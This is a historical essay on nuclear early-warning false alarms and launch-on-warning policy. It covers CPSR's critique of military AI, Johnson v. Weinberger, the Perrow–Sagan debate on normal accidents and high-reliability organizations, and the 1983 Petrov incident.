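Richard Garwin had tried to address the danger of accidents in his 1979–80 proposal for launching under attack. The system would be enabled only if American submarines became vulnerable. Under attack, it would launch perhaps 50 Minuteman missiles with unarmed warheads, and a coded message would arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that random signals would practically never match the launch code. With a 20-digit code and missiles receiving 1,000 random signals a minute, for example, a match would take about 190 billion years on average.

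Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading", because electrical noise is only one way a launch could go wrong. Leaders who believed a false report would send the genuine code. Garwin had also proposed relying on infrared satellites without waiting for radar, which meant giving up dual phenomenology. His plan to leave the warheads unarmed would prevent explosions after a mistaken launch, but the launch itself could still provoke the Soviet Union. Soviet radar operators would see 50 missiles coming and could not know that the warheads were harmless. On these points Borning had the better argument, though he did not refute Garwin's underlying claim that some risk of accident might be worth accepting to deter a deliberate attack.

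American safety also depended on Soviet computers. NATO was deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less and were far more accurate than earlier missiles with such short flight times. Soviet officials hinted that they might respond with launch on warning, although the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that they were adopting it. Borning could not find out whether the Soviet system had produced false alarms. He noted that a Soviet academician writing about accidental nuclear war had discussed only American false alarms. Soviet computing was several years behind, so American weapons that shortened Moscow's warning time made the Soviet Union rely more on equipment that was probably worse than NORAD's.

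### Strategic Computing and the argument from missile defence

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency announced Strategic Computing, a programme to develop artificial intelligence for uses such as driverless vehicles and battle management. Severo Ornstein, CPSR's first chairman, wrote the group's assessment with Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They argued that an intelligent program, like any other, may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee, and that nobody should use one to make decisions with potentially devastating consequences. The Pentagon wanted such machines partly to deal with uncertain situations, in which CPSR thought they would be least reliable.

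Smith reported that a Defense Department task force had compared existing research systems with military requirements and found that computing power would have to grow a billionfold. He added that artificial intelligence was about as far from human responsibility "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". His main argument did not depend on this judgment about the technology of 1985. He wrote that even a genuinely responsible computer would have to reason from a partial model and would sometimes be wrong.

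Smith applied the same reasoning to people, which is unusual in writing against automation. He thought anyone should be uneasy about a plan to have a machine decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, and also about a plan to have a person decide that quickly. People can often see that an instruction no longer fits the situation, but they need time to do it, so Smith proposed that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

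Smith also saw that people make a system harder to verify, because nobody can prove much about human behaviour. A designer who leaves them out can be more confident of how the machine will behave, but then nobody can correct its mistakes. The designers of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had relied on human operators, who then made the accident there worse. The example is a fair warning to both sides, since having people in the system had helped at NORAD but did harm at Three Mile Island.

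The best-known software dispute of the decade concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a Pentagon panel on its computers in 1985. The artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy accused the plan's critics of overstating their authority as computer scientists, arguing that no accepted principle of the field showed that such a program was impossible to write. In a letter that Neumann printed, Parnas answered that he had claimed only that nobody could know beforehand that such a program would work, though somebody might write one that did.

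Martin Moore, who wrote software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, replied that the existing early-warning system could not be fully tested either. The same was true of his own system, because a full test would mean blowing up a missile on purpose. Failing to destroy a stray missile could kill thousands of people, and destroying a space shuttle by mistake was "equally unthinkable". He still considered the risk acceptably low.

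This is a good objection to the view that an untested system is always too dangerous to use. But engineers have watched many rockets fly and know roughly what a stray one looks like, whereas nobody had ever seen a Soviet nuclear attack. Early warning was also tolerable without a full test because people checked its reports before anyone launched a missile. Moore expected that "sooner or later" some system, perhaps for launch on warning, would receive life-and-death authority over the whole planet, and he wanted the best programmers to work on it so that it would be reliable. Parnas and CPSR wanted instead to persuade governments not to build such a system.

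### Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who managed computers at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, on 29 February 1984 to get a court to rule on the policy. The deployment of American cruise missiles in Britain had prompted him to act, and CPSR advised him and endorsed the suit.

Johnson defined a launch-on-warning capability as any set of procedures under which missiles that could not be recalled might be launched after an electronic warning but before anyone had confirmed that fighting had begun. He limited his claim to peacetime. He argued that the response time was too short for the president or his agents to exercise "competent judgment", so the arrangement was essentially automatic and carried a substantial risk of war through computer error. He called it "doubly repugnant to the Constitution" because it took away both Congress's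 power to declare war and the president's power to command the armed forces. In a second count, he cited the duty under the United Nations Charter to settle disputes peacefully.

A district court dismissed the suit that July, and three appeal judges heard the case a year later. The hearing transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (Ninth Circuit, 1985), shows that the government's lawyer, John Penrose, made little effort to defend the policy itself. He told the judges that the issue was whether courts should decide the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain issues to Congress and the president. He said that military and diplomatic policy belonged to those branches and that judges had no workable standard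 for assessing it.

The judges challenged both sides. Penrose argued that a president may fight a limited war without a declaration, and that a nuclear launch would at least be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," a judge replied. Penrose also said that Congress had approved the capability by paying for it, but a judge replied that an appropriation did not amount to approval.

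A judge also stated Johnson's theory more strongly than his lawyer had, reasoning that if a machine would decide whether to strike, the earlier decision to install it was in effect a decision to go to war. This reasoning is sound if the machine has the authority to launch. It is much weaker for launch on warning as the United States planned it, because a president would still have to give the order. Johnson therefore had to argue that a few minutes were too few for that order to count as the president's decision. Whether they were too few is a question of fact and degree that lawyers could not settle from the definition in the complaint.

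A judge also put a hypothetical to Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson. If foreign bombers had been over American soil in about 1940, during a period of great tension, would the Constitution have required the president to wait for the bombs before acting? Penrose said it would not. The example was a serious difficulty for any claim that the country must absorb the first attack. But people can see and identify a bomber, and interceptors sent up by mistake can return.

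One judge kept asking Brisson whether the capability to launch on warning existed. She first said it did, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", and finally that the complaint might need amending. In November 1985 the court upheld the dismissal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions on hypothetical questions. The district court had dismissed the suit because it raised political issues, but the judges did not rely on that reason.

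The ruling did not settle whether the policy was lawful or safe. The war plan already contained a launch-on-warning option, but the secrecy around it, and the vagueness meant to worry Soviet planners, made it hard for Johnson to show a judge that there was a policy to challenge.

Johnson filed a second suit, which Borning describes as pending in 1987, claiming that the secretary of defense was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He also changed his complaint about who would decide, arguing that with so little time, the president's power would pass unlawfully to subordinates. This was closer to the government's real difficulty, because planners had worried for years about how to reach a president or a successor within minutes. In 1988 Judge Beezer wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion on a Californian's challenge to launch on warning, which was probably this case. No court ever ordered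 the government to give up the option.

### What the option was worth

During the 1985 hearing a judge remarked that the technology to respond "would be a powerful deterrent from shooting in the first place". This deterrence argument was the strongest reply to CPSR, because it does not require perfect computers. General Ellis of Strategic Air Command had told Congress that launch on warning was an option that "we have and must maintain", because an enemy could never be sure that the United States would not use it. Weinberger and General Vessey relied on the same argument in May 1983, when senators asked about putting the new MX missiles in old silos. They said the missiles would be vulnerable only if the country rode out the attack, but would not say whether it intended to do so.

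The computer scientists had no special knowledge of how much this uncertainty deterred Moscow. Borning did not estimate the chance of a deliberate attack, and without that estimate nobody could say whether an attack or a mistaken launch was the greater danger. But he could show that supporters of launch on warning also lacked a figure they needed. To claim that the risk of a mistaken launch was small enough, they had to know how reliable the system would be in conditions in which nobody had ever tested it.

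The deterrence argument also supports keeping launch on warning as an option better than it supports depending on it, a distinction the Office of Technology Assessment had drawn in 1981. Bruce Blair told Congress in the mid-1980s that the United States already relied heavily on launch on warning because it doubted it could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He considered the warning system fairly tolerant of faults, but not enough to justify such reliance.

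Blair's long-term alternative was "no immediate second use", under which the United States would not authorize any nuclear response until 24 hours after a Soviet attack. That would leave ample time to discover that a warning was false. Submarines could keep the weapons safe for a day but, as Borning acknowledged, the command system might not survive long enough to send them an order. A government that doubted its command system would survive had a reason to launch early, however good its warning computers were.

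## Are such accidents inevitable? The dispute among organization theorists, 1984–1995

Borning and Smith asked whether anyone could build a computer reliable enough to trust in a nuclear crisis. Over the same years, sociologists and political scientists asked a similar question about whole organizations, including the people who are supposed to catch the computer's mistakes. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. Researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful, because they had found organizations that did dangerous work and almost never failed. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to judge between the two views.

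### Four failures in thirteen seconds

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In his account, as retold in Ohio University's *Book Review*, two cooling pumps stopped and emergency pumps started in their place, but valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked their water. A repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

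All four failures happened within thirteen seconds. The operators then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, as their training required, and made things worse. More than half of the core melted. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators could easily have handled any of them separately. A presidential commission mainly blamed the operators. Perrow answered that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019).

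He thought two properties made a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators may not understand at the time. The encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents* gives the example of one fault that starts a fire while another silences the alarm. Engineers can't check every combination, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, not counting combinations of three or more.

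The second property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone has worked out what is wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can withdraw a bad decision and a department can replace an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, people understand what is happening. Perrow expected systems with both properties to have what he called normal accidents, or system accidents. He wrote that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," and he used "normal" in the same sense, to mean that such accidents were inevitable but could be rare.

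Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with something else. Perrow described a Ranger probe that reached the moon out of power because a safety device had short-circuited. An engineer he cited concluded that more redundancy gives equipment more chances to go off when it shouldn't. This applies directly to missile warning. Suppose three independent sensors each miss one attack in ten and give one false alarm a year. If any one of them can trigger an alert, the system will miss only one attack in a thousand but give three false alerts a year instead of one.

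Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in control. Tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so it requires central control and rehearsed responses. But in a complex system, only the people close to an unexpected fault can work out what it is, and they need the freedom to depart from the rules. He doubted that an organization could combine the two. On 3 June 1980, SAC's duty officer followed standing instructions and ordered the bomber crews to start their engines while officers elsewhere were still working out that the numbers on their screens made no sense.

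### What Perrow thought of missile warning

Later writers have used the theory to warn about nuclear forces. In *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for an intergovernmental conference in Vienna on nuclear weapons, Borrie (2014) applied it to "tightly coupled" systems for alerting and launching those weapons. Perrow's own chart of industries puts military early warning in the same corner as nuclear power plants, among systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

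According to the extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), Perrow described a missile warning system kept busy by atmospheric disturbances, flocks of birds and space launches, and concluded that "with so many warnings, the system probably has its responses worked out quite well." He thought this was true even of the false alarm on 9 November 1979. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004) reproduces a summary by the programmer Dan Bricklin, who took these pages as an example of how independent sensors can give operators the information they need.

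Perrow noticed a flaw that the June 1980 alarms shared with Three Mile Island. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. Similarly, the plant's operators knew what signal the valve had received but not whether the valve had moved.

The chart and the calmer pages are easier to reconcile if we treat detection and launch separately. The warning network was complex, but in 1979 and 1980 it left some slack between an alarm and any irreversible act. Officers could hold a conference, look at other sensors and recall the bombers. That is fairly loose coupling by Perrow's definition. Launch on warning would tighten the coupling, because nobody can recall a missile. Perrow's theory is therefore a stronger argument against launch on warning than against the warning system as he found it.

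He still wanted to abandon nuclear weapons, along with nuclear power. A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, also titled *Normal Accidents*, explains that he gave special weight to accidents whose victims would be bystanders and future generations. He compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with what the world would lose by giving it up, and he thought it would lose fairly little by giving up nuclear weapons. A supporter of deterrence would reject that last judgement, and the theory of accidents does not establish it.

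### Organizations that seldom fail

The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin wanted to explain why some organizations were almost free of errors even though they could not rely on trial and error to learn. In their kind of work, as a researcher quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* put it, "the first error was the last trial". Roberts made her early observations on Navy ships, according to Vanderbilt University. The group and its colleagues also studied air traffic control and electricity grid management, and others later studied fire-fighting teams. They spent much of their time observing routine, successful work, whereas Perrow had relied mostly on accident reports.

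Sagan condensed their findings into four conditions for safety. Leaders must make safety a priority and pay for it. The organization needs redundancy in both people and equipment. Front-line staff need a culture of reliability, which comes from constant practice and gives them the authority to act on their own judgement. And the organization has to keep learning from simulations as well as its own mistakes.

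On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and an officer supervises them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing. The Berkeley group used such practices to answer Perrow's dilemma about control, arguing that the same organization could work by strict hierarchy in routine conditions and hand decisions to the people on the spot when something went wrong.

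Harold Brown had told Carter something similar about NORAD, where several groups of trained people with separate information had caught a machine's error. If the Berkeley researchers were right, American nuclear command should have been among the safest organizations in the world, because it had money, discipline, constant drills and several layers of backup.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan treated nuclear weapons as a hard case for Perrow's theory, because both the safety record and the effort behind it looked so good. There had been no accidental nuclear war, so he could not test the competing theories by counting accidents. He looked instead for dangerous incidents known only to insiders, and asked whether each safeguard had worked as high-reliability theorists expected. A review, also titled *The Limits of Safety*, lists his main cases as the Cuban missile crisis,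 NORAD's later warning organization and the 1968 crash of a B-52 near Thule.

The most striking false warning came on 28 October 1962, the last morning of the Cuban crisis. American early-warning radars faced north to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, so the Air Force had hurriedly turned three other radars towards Cuba that month. One of them, at Moorestown, New Jersey, normally tracked satellites. Shortly before nine o'clock, its operators told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD passed the warning to SAC. The predicted time passed without any report of a nuclear explosion.

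Sagan found that several things had gone wrong together. Someone at Moorestown was running a test tape that simulated a missile launched from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators could not tell the two apart. The people who usually told Moorestown when to expect satellites had other work during the crisis. The overlapping radars, which should have been able to confirm or contradict the report, were not operating.

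None of these was a serious failure on its own. The tape was there to keep the operators prepared, and the satellite was in its proper orbit. But together they produced a report of an attack just as Moscow Radio was announcing that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba. The incident fits Perrow's description very well.

A second false warning came that afternoon, when operators of a radar that had just begun work at Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report had come from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the mistake. Again no explosion followed, and NORAD's commander gave the report little credence. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that new systems are more likely to give false alarms, and the crisis had forced the Air Force to rely on radars doing an unfamiliar job.

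Sagan also described dangerous incidents that did not involve radar. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there were to be no practice alerts, so they believed a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

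*Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) recounts a case from Sagan's book. An Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight when the alert began. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule on 26 October. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads might have thought the launch was an attack. American officers could have followed every procedure for checking their own warnings and still have frightened the other side.

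The Thule crash showed how a safeguard could create a false warning. After the lines to Thule went dead in 1961, SAC wanted an aircraft nearby that could report whether the radar station was still standing. In January 1968 a cabin fire brought down the B-52 doing this job, with four hydrogen bombs aboard, on the ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the station instead, SAC could have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to report on it. A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but it would have looked just like the start of a Soviet attack.

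Sagan compared the evidence with each of the four conditions.

| Condition | How it should prevent accidents | What Sagan found in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders give priority to safety | They pay for safeguards and accept delays | Safety competed with readiness and with the interests of each service |
| Redundancy | Backups catch a failed part | Backups sometimes failed together or caused new dangers |
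| A culture of reliability | Trained staff notice faults and act on them | Loyalty to the unit could lead people to hide mistakes |
| Learning | Each error makes the next less likely | Reports were incomplete, and similar errors came back |

Scott Sagan read the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as failures of learning, in a chapter called "Learning by Trial and Terror". A simulated attack had confused the warning system in 1962, and another did so in 1979. NORAD then promised stringent safeguards, but test data got into the live network twice more in March 1980. The common story that a technician had loaded the wrong tape also suited NORAD. As Perrow says of accident inquiries in general, blaming an operator suggests that the system only needs better operators.

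The evidence for this reading is good but mixed. The failed chip of June 1980 had nothing to do with test data, so that alarm did not repeat November's mistake. In both cases, however, NORAD lacked checks on what it sent out. NORAD learned from each fault after it appeared, and moving the tests to a separate building was a real improvement, but it was slower to look for similar faults that had not yet occurred. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* raises the question of whether anyone can design a safe system for a new technology without first learning through catastrophes, as steamship lines did. Nuclear command had to try to do so, with false alarms as its closest substitute for practice.

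### The 1994 symposium

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* printed a debate on Sagan's book in 1994. In a passage quoted by the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, Perrow called the book extraordinary and said it had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". He especially valued Sagan's attention to group interests, which *Normal Accidents* had treated lightly.

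In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte replied that his group had described how a few unusual organizations worked, and had never claimed that any organization meeting four conditions would be safe. On that view, Sagan had tested a theory nobody held. This is a fair complaint about the label, but it also makes the Berkeley research much less reassuring. If the conditions do not guarantee safety, officials could not point to NORAD's training and backups as proof that it was safe.

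The defenders of high reliability had a better argument in the safety record. Tens of thousands of nuclear weapons had existed for decades, through several crises and many equipment failures, and no accident had led to a nuclear explosion or a war. Sagan thought luck had played a large part, but his critics could reply that all of his incidents had ended safely, as they would with good safeguards. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, later observed that his near misses could support either view.

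The disagreement is partly about how many safeguards were still working each time. At Moorestown the test procedure, the satellite notices and the overlapping radar all failed. But the report concerned only one missile, and SAC knew that it came from an improvised system. Kennedy would still have had to order a response, and it is hard to believe that he would have done so before 9:02. At Volk Field, one man in a car seems to have been the last safeguard before the interceptors took off, though they carried air-defence weapons and were not going to attack the Soviet Union. These cases show, as Perrow said, that several safeguards can fail together, but not that war was close.

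Perrow's later work on chemical plants helps explain how a system could have many narrow escapes and no disaster. A leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. The American government afterwards counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some condition needed for mass deaths, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood. Perrow concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe, because so many things must coincide. This is a reason to expect few disasters even from a badly run system, so a long period without one is weak evidence that the system is well run.

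The critics also objected that no number of safe years can refute a theory that says an accident will happen "eventually", because its supporters can always say that the accident has not happened yet. Perrow had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1984, when he attributed the small number of serious accidents to the industry's short history. The industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as that one. He was right that this was little experience, and a serious accident did follow at Chernobyl in 1986. But he gave no rate, and without one a government can't use the theory to judge whether to expect an accidental war in ten years or in ten thousand.

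Normal accident theory makes some testable predictions, including that small failures will combine in unforeseen ways and that safety devices will sometimes cause trouble. Sagan found both. But because he was looking for incidents, his book cannot show how often they happened relative to the days when the safeguards worked. Perrow admitted that the best-known disasters since his book came out, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, were not true system accidents. He thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. If most catastrophes have ordinary causes, trying harder to prevent them is more worthwhile than the word "inevitable" suggests.

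### Leveson's criticism of both schools

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who specialises in software safety, thought the two schools had argued past each other for years. She and her colleagues began with Perrow's chart. If complex, tightly coupled industries were the most dangerous, nuclear weapons and airliners should have had bad records, but no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, and flying was very safe. Mining and oil refining, which should have been safer, had many accidents. Perrow could answer that miners mostly die in simple accidents, which his theory does not cover. But he had conceded in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

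Leveson and colleagues thought it was a mistake to classify whole industries by how tightly coupled they are. Coupling depends on design, and engineers can often choose how tight to make it. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. So the Berkeley group was also wrong to present air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that good habits had made safe.

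The carriers were a special case too. The researchers had watched them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little harm. In a war, speed and the needs of the battle would compete with safety. The carriers' technology had also changed slowly, which gave crews decades to learn it. Missile warning had to keep up with new weapons, and it had to be ready for a Soviet attack even when its new computers were not.

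Both schools also confused reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, and a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. The moonrise alarm at Thule and the crash of the Mars Polar Lander both happened although every part had worked as specified. The lander's legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, which was normal, but its software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

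For a nuclear force the two aims can conflict, as in *WarGames* when the Air Force replaces the officers who might refuse an order. An organization with excellent training and morale can still be pursuing the wrong goal, and doing it well.

Leveson and her colleagues agreed with Perrow that redundancy offers little protection against design errors. But they pointed out that it is among the least effective ways to make a system safer, and that it is usually better to remove the hazard or simplify the design. NORAD's repairs in 1980 included an extra screen that showed outgoing messages, which was one more thing to watch and maintain. They also included a new filler message, which removed a hazard and made the system simpler. Perrow's claim that safety measures add complexity is therefore true of the screen but not of the new message.

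Accidents are therefore less inevitable than Perrow claimed. Designers can prevent particular accidents, and sometimes whole classes of them, but only if they have recognised the hazards. Leveson accepted that in complex systems designers will miss some interactions.

### A person is part of the system

People have often cited the false alarms as a reason to keep a human being between the computer and the missiles. Perrow's theory partly supports this argument, because only someone free to think can recognise a combination of faults that no designer expected. Giving a machine launch authority would also make the system about as tightly coupled as a system can get. But the theory applies to the person as well. An officer works from the same displays, under the same rules and in the same few minutes, and may make a fault worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did by following their training.

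A case that Perrow took from the sociologist Scott Snook shows that requiring a human decision may not prevent a mistake. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. (In his entry, Perrow mistakenly puts this in Iran in 1991.) The weather was clear, the helicopters were on an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots called the helicopters on the radio and flew past for a look before firing. People made every decision, and they had more direct evidence than any officer at NORAD would have. But many small mistakes had led them to expect an enemy, and they mistook the helicopters for one.

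Adding a second or third person helps only if each has separate information and is free to disagree. Three officers who watch the same false display are not independent checks. In November 1979 the officers at SAC and the Pentagon helped because they had their own lines to the sensors.

A human check also needs a safe option to fall back on. Leveson and her colleagues noted that junior crew can safely be allowed to call off a carrier landing because they can stop a landing but can't order one. A plane that flies round again is usually safe. An officer who dismisses a missile warning is in the same position as long as the country can wait. Under launch on warning, neither choice is safe, because wrongly dismissing a warning or wrongly acting on one could be disastrous.

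The practical lesson is therefore mostly to loosen coupling, which is consistent with Schelling's case for forces that can wait. Perrow warned in the closing passage of *Normal Accidents*, which CAIDA quotes, that "better training alone will not solve the problem", because the danger came from systems that people had built and could change or abandon.

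## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and its fame since the 1990s

Perrow, Borning and the other critics of the 1980s relied on American failures because they knew of no others. The false alarm that later became the most famous happened at a Soviet command centre on 26 September 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened. The Soviet Union kept it secret, so it played no part in the campaign against launch on warning, in Johnson's lawsuit or in *Normal Accidents*.

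### Looking along the edge of the Earth

The alarm came from Oko ("eye"), a group of satellites that watched the American missile fields. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes how they worked. Each satellite followed a stretched orbit that ranged from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to almost 40,000 kilometres, with its highest point over the northern hemisphere. From there it viewed the United States at a very shallow angle, so a missile that had climbed out of the atmosphere would appear just beyond the planet's edge as a bright point against black space.

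Oko needed that dark background because its sensors could not pick out a rocket's flame against the Earth. Each satellite had a suitable view for only about six hours a day. Four could cover the whole day, but the design allowed for nine, partly so that sunlight would be unlikely to blind every satellite watching the same missile field.

The satellites were unreliable. Only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 blew up that way before the designers removed the charges in 1983. The military put the system on combat duty in 1982 anyway. The Soviet Union launched two more satellites in the first nine months of 1983, and both had self-destructed by mid-August.

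### Five launches from Montana

Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, spent most of his time improving Oko's software but also took shifts commanding its control centre, Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red letters. The computer rated the warning's reliability as high. It then reported four more launches, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". A Sun Journal profile describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up to look at Petrov, who told them over an intercom to sit down and get on with their work.

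The missiles seemed to be coming from Montana, where it was afternoon while it was night in Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base had lined up. High clouds normally scatter sunlight, but at this angle they could have acted as mirrors and sent a concentrated beam into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen the shallow view partly so that light would pass through more of the atmosphere, which would absorb stray sunlight, but clouds above most of the atmosphere would have defeated that precaution. The computer counted more launches as one cloud after another reflected the sunlight.

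Forden and his colleagues call this explanation a guess. They find some support for it in the Soviet decision to add a geostationary satellite the following year, which gave a second angle on the missile fields. But Podvig's history gives another good reason for that satellite, since it could keep watching when others failed, and reflections could blind it too. Podvig also reports that investigators later blamed software that could not handle reflected sunlight, which is better evidence for the explanation. As at Thule in 1960, the computer had misinterpreted a real signal.

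Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He knew that the military had rushed the system into service with faults. Neither the telescopes nor the ground radars showed a missile. He had also learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later said, as quoted in Sweeney (2022), *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*.

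The radars helped less than many accounts suggest. They could detect a missile only about 15 minutes before it landed, and its flight took about 30 minutes, so they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes. He was not sure he was right until the expected time of impact had passed without an explosion.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was good but not conclusive, because five missiles might have been an accidental launch or a limited strike. A stronger reason to hold back, which follows from Schelling's argument about forces that can wait, was that five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal. Even if all five were real, Moscow would have lost little of its ability to retaliate by waiting.

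### What Petrov told his superiors

Popular accounts often say that Petrov kept the alarm to himself. Kimball, for example, reports that he refused to pass it on to Moscow. Petrov encouraged this version when he told the BBC in 2013, "All I had to do was reach for the phone."

The alarm probably reached Moscow without Petrov passing it on. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the system sent its alerts to the Soviet General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues had been less certain, but noted that the General Staff seemed to have been calling Petrov for more information. Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), citing the journalist David Hoffman, reports that Petrov telephoned his commanders and told them the alarm was false. His contribution was therefore to contradict the computer. Podvig told Korducki that the Soviet military was fiercely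 proud of its computerised warning system, and that going against it required "courage and guts".

*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, says the faulty data reached the warning system's command post but never produced a formal warning of attack. The list gives little evidence, but its claim need not contradict the other accounts. The General Staff could have seen a satellite alert even if the full system, which also used radar, never declared that an attack was under way.

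Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not recorded events as they happened, and he was reprimanded for it. He thought they wanted a scapegoat. In 2004 he said that if he had been rewarded, "someone would have had to take the rap", probably including the influential scientists who had designed the system.

### How the story came out

General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed the incident in the early 1990s. He published his memoirs, titled "Unknown forces of the vanished superpower" in translation, in a Russian military history journal in 1993. Few people in the West noticed until newspapers took up the story in 1998 and 1999. Hoffman interviewed Petrov for *The Washington Post* and also reported there on the state of the same satellite system. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental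 Studies' *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System* dates two of his articles to 10 February 1999. They quoted Podvig as saying that only three satellites were still working and that the high-orbit system was blind for almost seven hours a day.

When *Peace Magazine* reprinted the Forden article as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the editors put Petrov's pension at about $55 a month and asked readers to send him money. Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* told the story at length and became the main source for later accounts. Petrov visited a former American missile site in 2007, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, and received the Dresden Prize in 2013. A documentary about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, came out in 2014. He died in May 2017, but the news took four months to spread. By then he was a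 standard example in campaigns against nuclear weapons, and he soon became one in arguments about artificial intelligence.

As the story spread, its central claim became more definite. The University of Notre Dame (2015) advertised the documentary by saying that Petrov's decision "prevented an erroneous retaliatory nuclear attack". An anniversary note, Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), says that if the United States had attacked, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated. That is surely true, but it does not show what Soviet leaders would have done about a false report of five missiles.

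Petrov gave inconsistent accounts of his own importance. He said that foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had only been doing his job. But he also told the BBC that "they were lucky it was me on shift", and believed that any of his colleagues would have reported the alarm as a real attack. Nobody can check what they would have done. Podvig (2025) writes that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear incidents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, one of which dates this alarm to July 1983. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

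### Would Moscow have retaliated?

Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, thought that Petrov might well have prevented a war. He believed that Soviet leaders would have ordered retaliation if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only minutes to decide. Podvig disagrees, and told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button."

| Question | Blair | Podvig |
|---|---|---|
| How did the Soviet Union plan to retaliate? | Very quickly, before the American missiles landed if necessary | After absorbing the attack, with the forces that survived |
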